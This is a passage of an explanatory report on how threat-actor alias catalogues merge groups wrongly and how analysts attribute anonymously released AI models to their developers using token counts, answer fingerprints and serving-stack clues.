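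Without that line, the cluster splits into two groups, one of 114 names and one of 400. The smaller group has 114 × 113 / 2 = 6,441 pairs of names and the larger has 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800, which makes 86,241 in total. The other 45,600 pairs, almost 35% of the original total, depended on that line. They included the claim that Lazarus is the same group as China's APT41.

Long chains are risky even when most of the links are good. If each link has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a chain of ten has only about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of being entirely correct. And if some links are overlaps rather than exact matches, the names at the two ends may not refer to the same group even if every link is correct.

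A line that is the only connection between two parts of a cluster is called a bridge, and a program can find all the bridges in a graph quickly. The number of pairs that depend on a bridge is the number of names on one side multiplied by the number on the other, so a bridge between groups of 114 and 400 names supports 45,600 pairs. An analyst can use this figure to decide which links to check first. A new name with a single alias is also joined to its cluster by a bridge, but in a cluster of 514 names only 513 pairs depend on it.

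This method can show that a lot depends on a link but not whether the link is wrong, and Roa and colleagues say that public information is generally not enough to settle that. It also misses mistakes in densely connected parts of the graph. Roa and colleagues found no clear divisions among the names connected with Winnti, which have so many links between them that removing any one changes little.

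### Grizzly Steppe and the two Operation Daybreaks

The researchers traced some of the bad links to their origin. In December 2016 the US government used "Grizzly Steppe" for Russian hacking operations that included the break-in at the Democratic National Committee. In its report, the government named two groups that had taken part, APT29 from summer 2015 and APT28 from spring 2016. But the MISP catalogue listed Grizzly Steppe as an alias of APT29. The graph also linked Grizzly Steppe to APT28, so the two groups ended up in one cluster, although they belong to different Russian agencies.

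None of the four relations in the table fits this case, because Grizzly Steppe is an operation and the other two names refer to groups. The catalogue should record that both groups took part in the operation. Anyone compiling a catalogue therefore has to identify what kind of thing each name refers to before recording how two names are related.

The second mistake arose because two groups' operations happened to share a name. A group called DarkHotel carried out an "Operation Daybreak" in December 2015, using a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash software. In March 2016, another group, known as Reaper or APT37, carried out a different "Operation Daybreak", also using an unknown flaw in Flash. ETDA, a Thai government agency, publishes an encyclopedia of attackers and warns in both groups' entries that the operations are not the same. One of the mappings did not reflect this warning and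 combined the two groups' aliases into one cluster because of the shared name.

Attaching each name to the firm that coined it would prevent some of these collisions, because two firms' uses of "Operation Daybreak" would then be separate points in the graph. Roa and colleagues did this where they could, but they found no owner for 60% of the names, including "Operation Daybreak".

### What public catalogues can and can't do

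Public catalogues are the usual place to look up an alias. They include MITRE's catalogue, Malpedia, ETDA's encyclopedia and MISP, a community project whose data other programs can read directly. The catalogues differ in how many groups they list and how freely they add aliases, as the figures from Roa and colleagues show.

| Catalogue | Groups listed with aliases | Average number of aliases | Most aliases for one group |
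|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 341 | 3.55 | 39 |
| Malpedia | 314 | 3.85 | 41 |
| ETDA | 270 | 4.98 | 46 |
| MITRE | 175 | 2.93 | 15 |

MITRE seems to be the most cautious of the four. But these figures can't establish which catalogue is right, and the catalogues' compilers mostly have to rely on what firms have published. Agreement between catalogues is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one compiler may have copied an alias from another, or both may have taken it from the same blog post. The lists generally don't include the name of the firm that coined each alias.

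Merging catalogues more carefully helps to some extent. Yin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *APT-ClaritySet*, collected 1,553 names for about 960 possible groups to label a large set of malware consistently. They merged two entries if their lists of aliases were similar enough, giving more weight to authoritative sources, and sent unclear cases to experts. On the overlap measure that Saha and colleagues used for techniques, two entries with ten names each that share only one would score 1/19, or about 0.05, because they have one name in common out of 19 distinct names. A sensible threshold would keep these entries separate, whereas Roa and colleagues' method would merge them. The stricter rule prevents errors like Operation Daybreak but could miss a true match between entries that share only one name.

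Three experienced analysts checked a sample that focused on the doubtful matches, and they agreed almost completely. This shows that the procedure is consistent, though the same public reports could have misled all three. Yin and colleagues unified 45 (11%) of their 401 records with conflicting names. Those corrections mattered more than one might expect from so few, because the researchers report that the whole process brought 36% of the malware samples in the final collection under a single standard name.

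### Rules for choosing names

Another approach is to prevent new aliases. *Recommendations on Naming Threat Actors* (Dulaunoy and Bourmeau, 2024), a draft standard for the MISP community, advises firms to search existing databases before naming a group, and to reuse an existing name if the group matches. A new name should be a single word that isn't in the dictionary and has nothing to do with the group's tools. "APT-1" and "TA-505" are good examples. "ShadyRAT" is a bad one because it could mean the group or its malware, and "Group 3" is bad because people use the phrase for so many other things.

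The draft also recommends a public registry that records when each name was coined. *Introducing the MISP Threat Actor Naming Standard* (2024) recommends that organisations reuse the identifiers in existing databases. These are UUIDs, long codes that stay the same even if the name changes. Two databases that use the same UUID refer to the same entry, even if they spell its name differently.

These rules would solve the problems of inconsistent spelling and names shared by coincidence, such as the two Operation Daybreaks. They would help much less when firms disagree about where one group ends and another begins. A firm can reuse a name "if the group matches" only after working out whether it does, which is the hard part. Unit 42 stopped borrowing other firms' names because it did not want to be tied to their definitions. Large firms have also gone in the opposite direction on style. Nineteen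 months after the draft appeared, Google introduced two-word names, many made of ordinary dictionary words, such as LAKE RELIC and TIDE CASTLE.

### The mapping by Microsoft and CrowdStrike

In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that their analysts were matching the two firms' groups directly. CrowdStrike said they had already reconciled more than 80 groups. It contrasted this with earlier attempts, in which outsiders read two firms' blog posts and tried to judge whether they described the same group. Secureworks had published its own list since 2020, as Sophos notes, but in the new project each firm's analysts could consult their own unpublished records.

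This should make the matches more reliable than those in a public catalogue, but outsiders still have to take them on trust because the companies did not publish the telemetry behind them. The list also covers only some of each firm's names. Roa and colleagues counted 241 CrowdStrike names and 200 in Microsoft's current system, so 80 matches would cover about a third of CrowdStrike's names and 40% of Microsoft's. Many of the unmatched names may refer to groups that only one of the firms can see.

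heise complained that to use the first version, somebody dealing with an attack would have to download a compressed Excel file, unpack it and search it by hand. A more serious problem is that the table matches names without giving the reasons, so an analyst who finds two names in one row can't tell whether the firms compared five shared intrusions or fifty.

Microsoft said at the launch that Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 would also contribute, and CrowdStrike planned a small working group led by the two founders. In late July 2026, CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* still described the same companies as having signed on. In its announcement that month, Google promised to preserve other firms' aliases and make mapping easier, but it didn't mention the joint project or what it had supplied to it. Microsoft has also maintained its own list of old and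 new names. Some entries in the version published on 6 March (Microsoft, 2026) include other organisations' names for the group.

Any such list needs constant maintenance. Google's renaming alone made dozens of entries out of date, and groups can also split, merge or change their methods. If a list records only the current match, a reader can't tell whether that match was correct when an older report came out.

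### Whether one standard is possible

Writing in Just Security, Easterly and Martin welcomed the mapping but said they want a single public system that no vendor owns. They point out that NATO has standard names for aircraft and missiles, and doctors around the world use the same codes for diseases. They think the security industry could do the same but lacks the will. They suggest that governments attribute attacks sooner and use standard names when they do. Governments could also use public contracts to encourage firms to adopt the names, and insurers could take the names into account when setting policy terms.

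CrowdStrike called a universal naming standard "not practical", and a Microsoft spokesperson told Lyons of The Register that imposing one would be technologically difficult and might affect intelligence. The main reason is that firms can't show each other all their evidence. CrowdStrike mentions duties to protect customers' data, concerns about intellectual property, and differences between countries' laws. It also argues that separate names let firms warn the public quickly, without waiting for the whole industry to agree.

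Roa and colleagues explain why the comparison with other sciences fails. A star catalogue gives each star's position, so an astronomer can point a telescope at it and find the same star in another catalogue. Even so, astronomers only set up a working group to standardise star names in 2016. But nobody can observe a past intrusion again, and the firm that recorded it may be the only one with the data. The same objection applies to the examples from medicine and defence, since a second doctor can examine a patient and several countries can photograph the same aircraft. Anonymous AI models are more like stars because researchers can test them again, at least while they remain available.

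The argument from private telemetry is a strong objection to a standard that requires everyone to agree on where each group begins and ends, but a weaker one to a shared registry in which each firm's group has its own permanent number and analysts record how the groups are related. Competitors can still compare evidence, as Microsoft and CrowdStrike did for more than 80 groups. Extending this to the whole industry is difficult because the 17 naming systems that Roa and colleagues identified form 136 possible pairs, though in some pairs both systems belong to the same company.

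Governments could settle some cases, but the organisations they name may not match the firms' groups either. For example, the White House named the SVR after the SolarWinds hack, but that didn't settle which activity Mandiant should include in APT29.

As a compromise, CrowdStrike has proposed a regular joint assessment of the most serious threats, modelled on the National Intelligence Estimates that US intelligence agencies write together. Easterly and Martin say that such proposals have made little progress. Still, the idea suits the problem, because only about 20 alias clusters have 15 or more names. A joint review could start with those and skip the hundreds of groups with only one or two.

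## Anonymous AI model releases from 2024 to 2026

In most anonymous releases, the platform offering the model knows who developed it, and the developer usually claims the model within days or weeks.

Anonymous releases began on blind-comparison sites, where a user sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMSYS ran one of these sites, and its policy, quoted in Willison (2024), let developers test a model anonymously as long as its weights weren't open and it wasn't available through a public API. OpenAI tested GPT-4o there in spring 2024 as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

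OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one API, adopted the idea a year later. OpenRouter's *"Stealth" model* (2025) announced Quasar Alpha on 3 April 2025 as the first unreleased model that all its users could try. Quasar Alpha turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Polaris Alpha was a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Sherlock Alpha was a version of xAI's Grok. Xi's *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) counts 20 such releases by nine developers in 2025 and 2026.

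Platforms that host anonymous models have to hide more than the provider's name. Roo Code explains in *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* that raw error messages can give a provider away, so the company standardized them. This is a problem for analysts, because two unrelated models may return identical errors if the same platform rewrote both.

### What developers gain and what users give up

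*有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), cites OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah on Quasar Alpha. He said the platform and the developer wanted to see how people would use and judge a model without knowing who had made it. A free trial also shows a developer which tasks people use the model for, which helps it set prices and decide what to improve.

GeekPark also describes a commercial motive for releasing models anonymously. Many Chinese developers are well known abroad, but few people there have used their models. Programmers who might ignore another launch by one of these companies may still try a free model with a mysterious name. Speculation about who made the model is free publicity, but the developer benefits fully only if it identifies itself.

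OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) describes free access as given in return for users' content, and allows the platform to withhold a developer's name at the developer's request. The developer receives a coded identifier instead of the user's name and must not try to identify the user. These rules offer little protection if a prompt contains a company's source code.

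The rules on what developers may do with prompts vary by model. Hunter Alpha's developer logged everything and could use it to improve the model, while Ox Alpha's developer kept prompts but promised not to train on them. According to GeekPark, users of Ox Alpha saw conflicting policies. OpenRouter told them that the provider retained prompts and answers, but OpenCode, a programming tool offering the same model, emphasised that nothing was retained.

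This is also a legal problem for European companies. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* points out that data protection law requires a contract with a named processor, which is impossible if the processor is anonymous. A company could wait for the developer to identify itself, but the free period may end before the company's lawyers approve a trial. Arselene Sakly, an AI specialist interviewed in Lamari's *Mystery AI model sparks debate over transparency and ethics* (2026), thinks users should know who developed a model, what data shaped it and what happens to their conversations.

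The licence for these models prohibits reverse engineering, excessive numbers of requests and the publication of confidential technical information about a model's performance. It is unclear whether an analyst would break these rules by sending a thousand test prompts and publishing the results.

### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, the same day as Healer Alpha, which could also process images and sound. Hunter Alpha was free, and its page listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of a million tokens.

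Many people concluded that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4, the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Reuters report in The Standard gives most of the reasons. Chinese media expected V4 as early as April, with similar specifications. In Reuters' tests, Hunter Alpha's answers described it as a Chinese model with training data ending in May 2025, the same date as in answers from DeepSeek's chatbot. The answers did not name Hunter Alpha's developer. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer, thought its reasoning style was also a clue because that is "hard to disguise".

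Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, disagreed at the time. He found the speculation understandable but said the model's architecture didn't fully match DeepSeek's known models (Jungco, 2026, *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*).

Others suspected Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), a blog post, linked the models to Zhipu because the OpenRouter account that listed them had also listed Pony Alpha, which Zhipu had claimed in February. But the account belonged to OpenRouter itself, so sharing it was not evidence of a shared developer. Hunter Alpha's identifier was "openrouter/hunter-alpha", and OpenAI's Quasar Alpha had used the same "openrouter/" prefix a year earlier.

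On 18 March the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build" of its model MiMo-V2-Pro. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) now identifies the model the same way, and OpenRouter's *Healer Alpha* (2026) identifies the other model as an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni. The platform's agreement supports Xiaomi's claim because OpenRouter had dealt with the provider and could have contradicted a false one.

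In hindsight, the case for DeepSeek was weak. Nobody outside DeepSeek could examine V4, so people were comparing one unknown model with rumours about another. Any developer that stopped collecting data in the same month would have produced a model with the same cutoff date, and a model can also learn to state a cutoff date from another model's outputs. Being Chinese, large and free did little to distinguish the model from others.

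The resemblance in reasoning style may have been real. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's MiMo team, used to work at DeepSeek and mentioned "building DeepSeek R1" when explaining the team's speed. People bring their working habits to a new company, although Reuters reported no evidence that this had made the two companies' models similar. An analyst could therefore have noticed a real resemblance and still named the wrong developer.

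### The releases of 2026

The table lists ten anonymous releases from February to September 2026. Dashes mark details that the reports and listings leave out.

| Code name | Released | Main public guesses | Developer and model | Days until confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | Zhipu, Anthropic, DeepSeek | Zhipu, GLM-5 | 5 |
| Aurora Alpha | 9 February | – | None named by 24 November | More than 288 |
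| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | DeepSeek | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 |
| Healer Alpha | 11 March | DeepSeek, Zhipu | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Omni | – |
| Elephant Alpha | About 13 April | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Ant Group, Ling-2.6-flash | – |
| HappyHorse | About April | – | Alibaba, HappyHorse | A few |
| Owl Alpha | 28 April | – | – | – |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Zhipu, Microsoft | Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 |
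| Union Alpha | 16 September | OpenAI, Zhipu | Unbiased, Pareto | 44 at most |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September | – | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash | 37 at most |

Some entries are better supported than others. Zhipu told Yicai Global that Pony Alpha was GLM-5 (*Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*), and OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) names Zhipu as Ox Alpha's developer. The date and guesses for Elephant Alpha are less certain because they come from gentic.news' *Stealth 100B Model Appears on OpenRouter, Sparking Speculation* (2026), an AI-generated article that describes the model without naming it. Design for Online's *Owl Alpha* (2026) gives a release date but lists only OpenRouter as the provider.

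Alibaba entered HappyHorse, a video generation model, in a blind ranking run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis instead of putting it on OpenRouter. It reached first place, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou, before Alibaba identified itself as the developer.

The upper limits for the two September models come from OpenRouter's *Stealth* (2026), which had named both developers by 30 October. The same page still described Ox Alpha's developer as anonymous two months after Zhipu had claimed the model, so checking one page is not enough to record a model as unclaimed.

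Public guesses about who made anonymous models have a mixed record. Pony Alpha was Zhipu's GLM-5. By the company's own figures, in *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), 25% of users thought it was Anthropic's Claude, 20% DeepSeek and 10% Grok, while the rest, about 45%, correctly guessed GLM-5. The correct answer was the most common guess, but more than half of the users were wrong.

Attribution was more clearly successful for Ox Alpha. Users compared how it split text into tokens with how Zhipu's models did, and most concluded that Zhipu had developed it, though a rival analysis pointed to Microsoft.

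However, both successes involved Zhipu, which people also wrongly suggested for Hunter Alpha, Healer Alpha and Union Alpha. Once a developer has released one model anonymously, it becomes an obvious suspect for the next anonymous model, whether or not the evidence points to it.

Comparing an anonymous model with known models can't identify a developer whose models aren't in the comparison, as happened with Union Alpha. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*, a Chinese news article, quotes one user who thought the model sounded like GPT and another who had seen many people compare it with Zhipu's GLM models. Neither mentioned its actual developer, Unbiased. Mike Gannotti, whose team ran 157 tests on the model, sensibly declined to guess and dismissed the community's fingerprinting as rumour.

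### Testing a grouping by code name

Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha, Healer Alpha, Elephant Alpha, Owl Alpha and Ox Alpha all appeared on OpenRouter between February and August 2026. An analyst who knew nothing about the platform might put all six into one developer cluster (a set of anonymous releases judged to come from one unidentified developer) because they share a site and the word "Alpha".

Six models make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and only two of those pairs are known to share a developer:

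- Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha, both from Xiaomi
- Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha, both from Zhipu

The grouping would therefore be right for 2 of 15 pairs, a pairwise precision of about 13%, with 100% recall. "Alpha" is OpenRouter's naming habit, so it links each model to the platform but provides no information about who trained it.

This count treats Owl Alpha as the only model from its developer and leaves out Aurora Alpha, which nobody is known to have claimed. Neither choice affects the conclusion much. Including Aurora Alpha would raise the number of pairs to 21, and only 7 of them would be right even if both it and Owl Alpha came from Xiaomi.

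Grouping the names by theme helps a little. Four of the six names are animals, which makes six possible pairs, and one of those pairs came from the same developer. Hunter and Healer sound like game characters, and they also came from the same developer. Grouping by theme would therefore get two of seven pairs right, or 29%, but it's easy to find a theme once the answers are known. Pony Alpha and HappyHorse both had horse names in the Chinese Year of the Horse but came from different companies.

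The release date is a better clue in this small set. Only Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha appeared on the same day, so grouping models by release day would have produced one pair, correctly. It would have missed the two Zhipu models, which appeared more than six months apart. One correct pair is far too little evidence for a general rule, because a platform could easily launch two companies' models on the same day.

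An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by treating one company's different names as different developers. The developer of Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha appears in reports as Zhipu, Z.ai, ZAI or Knowledge Atlas Technology. A register that listed "Zhipu" and "ZAI" separately would attribute the two models to different developers, even though the same company had claimed both.

### Leaks and models that nobody claims

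Other models appear anonymously because someone leaks them without the developer's consent. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded the weights of "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old Mistral model.

An analyst with leaked weights has to ask separately who trained the model and who uploaded it. The style of the model's answers may help identify the developer, but identifying the uploader depends on account records and on who had access to the files. Confusing the two would be like attributing an intrusion to the malware's author when another group had stolen and used the malware.

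Other previews remain unclaimed, as far as is known. OpenRouter's *Aurora Alpha* (2026) describes a fast reasoning model for coding assistants and real-time conversation, released on 9 February. The page still named no developer on 24 November, although the developer may have come forward elsewhere. Xi mentions a release, apparently a model called Big Pickle, that had stayed anonymous for over eight months.

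In both documented cases, a platform or service probably knows who supplied the model. Neither case involves downloadable weights from an uploader nobody can identify, which would be the closest equivalent to an intrusion by an unknown attacker. Xi studied models that people use through an API, so his count of 20 doesn't measure how often such uploads happen.

### Which developers end up in the record

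Most of the confirmed cases come from companies that used an anonymous preview to attract attention before a launch. These companies had a reason to identify themselves and usually had a date in mind. A developer who wanted to stay hidden would be much less likely to appear in a table of confirmed cases.

Averaging only the claimed models understates how long models stay anonymous. Zhipu claimed Pony Alpha after 5 days and Ox Alpha after 6, and Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha after 7, an average of 6 days. If Aurora Alpha was still unclaimed on 24 November, including it would raise the average to at least 76 days, and the average would keep rising until someone claimed the model.

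It may also make identification look easier. A developer who plans to claim a model next week has little reason to change its tokenizer or retrain it to write differently. Some clues may even be deliberate. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Pony Alpha called itself GLM in response to certain prompts and arrived just when Zhipu had said GLM-5 was due. A developer determined to hide would probably avoid leaving either clue.

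The confirmed cases are still a useful test of attribution methods, because the developers took some precautions. Hunter Alpha's answers did not reveal who had made it, and most users did not learn for a week that it was Xiaomi. But these developers needed to keep their secret only briefly. Only ten of the 20 releases that Xi counted can be used, because the others lack a known developer, a surviving record of their specifications at launch, or both. Aurora Alpha and Big Pickle would be harder tests, but nobody can score a guess about either until its developer is known.

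## Linking an anonymous model to its developer

Grouping anonymous models by code name linked many models from different developers. Testing the models gives better clues, such as how each one divides text into tokens, which answers it favours and what error message a failed request returns. But these clues may identify a model or a set of servers without identifying the company that trained the model.

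### What each kind of evidence identifies

A model's answers, tokenizer and weights are evidence about the model itself. Error codes, limits on prompt length and the handling of video mostly depend on the serving stack, which is the hardware and software that run the model and answer requests to it. The account that listed the model, the timing of its release and its documentation are evidence about the people behind it.

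| Evidence | What it can identify | Can it link two anonymous releases? | Why a match can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | The tokenizer | Yes | Another developer may use the same tokenizer |
| Typical answers | A model or its relatives | Yes | Both may share a base model or training data |
| Weights | A common ancestor | Yes, if both are downloadable | Anyone can build on open weights |
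| Error codes and limits | The serving stack | Yes, unless the platform sets them | Two companies may use the same host |
| Video handling | The software that converts video into tokens | Yes | Other developers may use the same software |
| Account | Whoever listed or uploaded the model | Yes, unless it is the platform's own | The uploader may not be the developer |
| Timing | A company with a launch due | Rarely | Several companies may launch in the same month |
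| Documentation | Whoever wrote it | Weakly | The platform may have written it |

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report by Cisco and the model-testing company VAIL, similarly distinguishes between the organisation that publishes a model, the origin of its weights, the origin of its training data and the organisation that operates it. Up to four different parties could be involved.

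The security firm Netcraft concluded that some websites offering chats with Ox Alpha had no connection to the model's developer. It found that these sites suffered the same outages as users of the free API, so they were probably just passing requests to it. An analyst who tested one of these sites could have identified the model correctly without learning anything about who ran the site.

Asking the model who developed it doesn't help much. Xi counts about 300 attempts by users to make Ox Alpha reveal its identity, and none produced a credible answer. Related models that people ran on their own computers sometimes claimed to be Claude.

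### Counting tokens

Developers rarely change their tokenizers, and an API normally reports how many tokens each request used. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) used these counts to investigate the anonymous model Pony Alpha two days after it appeared.

One tokenizer might treat "elephant" as a single token, while another might split it into "ele", "p", "h" and "ant". The reported token count also includes hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request, so the analyst has to compare two requests. If "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" uses 2,018, then "elephant" added four tokens, however long the hidden instructions are.

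davedean measured 17 short strings this way and ran the same strings through four public tokenizers. The tokenizer of GLM-4, an older Zhipu model, gave the same count as Pony Alpha for 16 of them. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 matched on 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on 10 each.

Six of the strings, including "Hello, world!", did not help separate the candidates, because all four tokenizers gave the right count for them. For only two strings, a 15-digit number and a pair of control markers that GLM models use, was GLM-4's tokenizer the only one to give the right count. These two deserve the most weight, just as analysts comparing intrusions give more weight to a rare overlap.

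The string that didn't match GLM-4 was three emoji, which took seven tokens instead of nine. davedean thought this supported a newer GLM model with a slightly updated tokenizer. The guess was reasonable, and Pony Alpha did turn out to be GLM-5. But a perfect match would also have counted in favour of GLM, so the mismatch can't have added much support.

As davedean points out, token counts identify a family of tokenizers, not a particular model. To narrow the match from a GLM tokenizer to GLM-5, davedean relied on reports that Zhipu would release that model that month.

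Short strings can also match by coincidence. Xi's test sends the same prompts to the anonymous model and a known one, then compares their token counts. If the models share a tokenizer, the difference between the counts should be the same for every prompt, because it comes only from their hidden instructions. Ox Alpha used exactly 75 more tokens than Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on every prompt in the main test, whether short or long, English or Chinese. Three unrelated models matched nearly as well until Xi tried longer prompts.

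| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short prompts | Difference across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| step-3.7-flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| kimi-k3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

With only short prompts and a tolerance of two tokens, Xi would have accepted all three unrelated models along with GLM-5.3 and its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The full set of prompts ruled out the unrelated models but couldn't distinguish between the two GLM versions, which share a tokenizer.

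In another run, one prompt used 105 tokens the first time Xi sent it to Ox Alpha and 20 the next time, so Xi excluded it from the comparison with every candidate. An analyst should set a rule for such cases in advance, because otherwise it is tempting to discard only the prompts that count against a match.

### Fingerprints from a model's answers

A model fingerprint is a set of measured behaviours used to tell one model from others. The tool LLMmap sends a model eight carefully designed questions and compares the answers with those of models it has learned to recognise. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that LLMmap can identify 42 model versions.

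Bruckner's own method uses much simpler questions, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to favor particular answers. In 30 attempts, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Meta's Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53. Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, and collected 326,047 responses for $34.44.

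He compared models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models give each answer equally often and 1 if they have no answers in common. The divergence is the mean of the two models' distances from the average of their answer frequencies. Suppose one model always answers 42, while another answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time. The average is 75% for 42 and 25% for 37. The first model's distance from this average is 0.415 and the second's is 0.208, so the divergence is 0.31.

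The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.140, compared with 0.463 between different models. When Bruckner set the threshold so that the method rejected true matches as often as it accepted false ones, both error rates were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, or about 120 requests, the error rate rose to 10.6%.

An error rate of 7.3% is good for checking a single claim, such as whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. It is much less adequate for finding an unknown model in a long list, because an analyst who compared the model with 164 wrong candidates would expect about 12 of them to pass the test.

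Bruckner also tried to identify each model's family from its nearest neighbour. This worked 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. It worked best for GLM. Ten of the 12 GLM models had another GLM model as their nearest neighbour, and no model from another family had a GLM model as its nearest neighbour.

The serving stack affects these results too. In random comparisons, a true match scored closer than a false one 97% of the time, but only 88% of the time when the reference answers came from a different provider. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists other factors that can disturb a behavioural fingerprint, including hidden instructions, refusal policies, prompt filters and model updates. Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, so his method may not suit some of the newest anonymous releases.

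### When the right answer is not on the list

Most fingerprinting tests include the correct model among the candidates, but an anonymous release may come from a company that isn't on the list, as Union Alpha did. A classifier that cannot reject every candidate will then attribute the release to the wrong company.

Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *FLIPS*. They asked each model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and calculated 57 statistics, including how often the sequence switched between the words. They tested 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models, varying the hidden instructions, the randomness of the answers or the compression of the weights. When all 237 were among the candidates, the method identified the right configuration 77% of the time after 32 requests. LLMmap, which was designed to ignore such differences,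 reached at most 33% when adapted to this task.

The researchers then left 10% of the configurations out of the training data. The method flagged only 41% of the samples from these omitted configurations as unfamiliar, and only 23% of all the samples it flagged came from them. In 1,000 samples, about 96 would come from omitted configurations. The method would flag roughly 40 of these and assign the other 56 or so to the wrong configuration. It would also wrongly flag about 130 samples from configurations that were in the training data.

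This test differs from the search for an unknown developer because most of the hidden configurations closely resembled a known one, often with only the hidden instructions changed. The method rarely confused two base models, and it was better at recognising unfamiliar configurations when they differed more from the known ones. A model from a new developer might therefore be easier to recognise as unfamiliar, but the test doesn't show how much easier.

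The first version of the paper reported 96% accuracy after eight requests, but the software had revealed the answer by filling in missing values with an average for the correct configuration. Without that leak, the original method scored 24.6%. The researchers corrected the paper and improved the method, which now reaches 60% after eight requests.

### Ox Alpha, from 20 to 26 August 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Six days later, Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and OpenCode. It was free and could process text, images and video. Zhipu was an obvious candidate for its developer because of Pony Alpha.

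Better evidence had appeared by 23 August. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) described modelprint, a tool by a developer known as unclecode that sends nine probes to an API and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token counts. No other company's best candidate matched more than two token counts.

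Xi reached a similar conclusion from measurements dated the same day. Xi compared context windows and maximum answer lengths, which narrowed OpenRouter's catalogue from 422 models to six candidates. GLM-5.3 was one of them, even though it didn't accept video and Ox Alpha did. Xi treats such a difference as a warning rather than a reason to eliminate a model, because a preview may have features that the public version lacks.

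Because developers often change specifications after release, Xi compares the original ones, using archived pages if necessary. Ox Alpha's context window was 1,048,576 tokens, but the finished model's was 1,310,720. An analyst who looked only at the later figure might have rejected a true match.

The token test then pointed to the GLM family, and Xi attributed Ox Alpha to the GLM-5.3 line without predicting the exact version. For future cases, Xi recommends publishing a hash of the prediction before the developer is known. The hash hides the prediction but lets readers check later that nobody has changed it. Xi acknowledges that dated files alone are weaker proof, because the analyst controls the dates.

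On 25 August Jonathan Turner published a longer comparison on X, which Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) summarises. Ox Alpha's token counts matched GLM-5.3's on all 50 test strings. Xiaomi's MiMo matched on 18, Google's Gemini on 11, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi on 9 each.

Turner also reported that Ox Alpha converted four video clips into 296, 296, 884 and 1,064 tokens, the same counts as Zhipu's GLM-5V-Turbo. This suggests that both models used the same method to prepare video, but four clips are a small sample, and two of them gave the same count.

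Ox Alpha's error messages suggested that it ran on Zhipu's servers. Faulty requests returned the codes 1210 and 1214, with the same text as the errors from Zhipu's public GLM-5.3 service. Two companies would be unlikely to write identical messages independently, but Zhipu could have been hosting another company's model.

These measurements came from other people, including unclecode, and Turner hadn't repeated them. Tabbit couldn't recheck the original article. Anyone who treated modelprint and Turner's article as separate confirmations may have counted some of the same tests twice.

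### The rival explanations for Ox Alpha

Some testers thought Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, a tokenizer from OpenAI. The newsletter item *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reported that this had shifted speculation towards MAI 2, a forthcoming Microsoft model. But OpenAI has published cl100k_base, so any developer can use it or add tokens to it. If a company had extended it, many English strings would give the same token counts under the original and extended tokenizers, so the apparent match with OpenAI wouldn't contradict a match with GLM. Chinese text and unusual control markers would better distinguish the two tokenizers.

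The newsletter also mentioned DeepSeek as a candidate because DeepSeek's V4 model had supposedly debuted as Hunter Alpha. Xiaomi had claimed Hunter Alpha five months earlier, so the newsletter was using an already corrected attribution as evidence in a new case.

The advertised computing capacity was another clue, but it was a poor guide to how much computing power the developer was actually using. OpenCode advertised 100 trillion tokens a day, which might suggest a company as large as Google, but Tabbit quotes OpenCode as saying that Ox Alpha processed 26 trillion tokens in four days, or about 6.5 trillion a day. Gemini's token counts were also a poor match.

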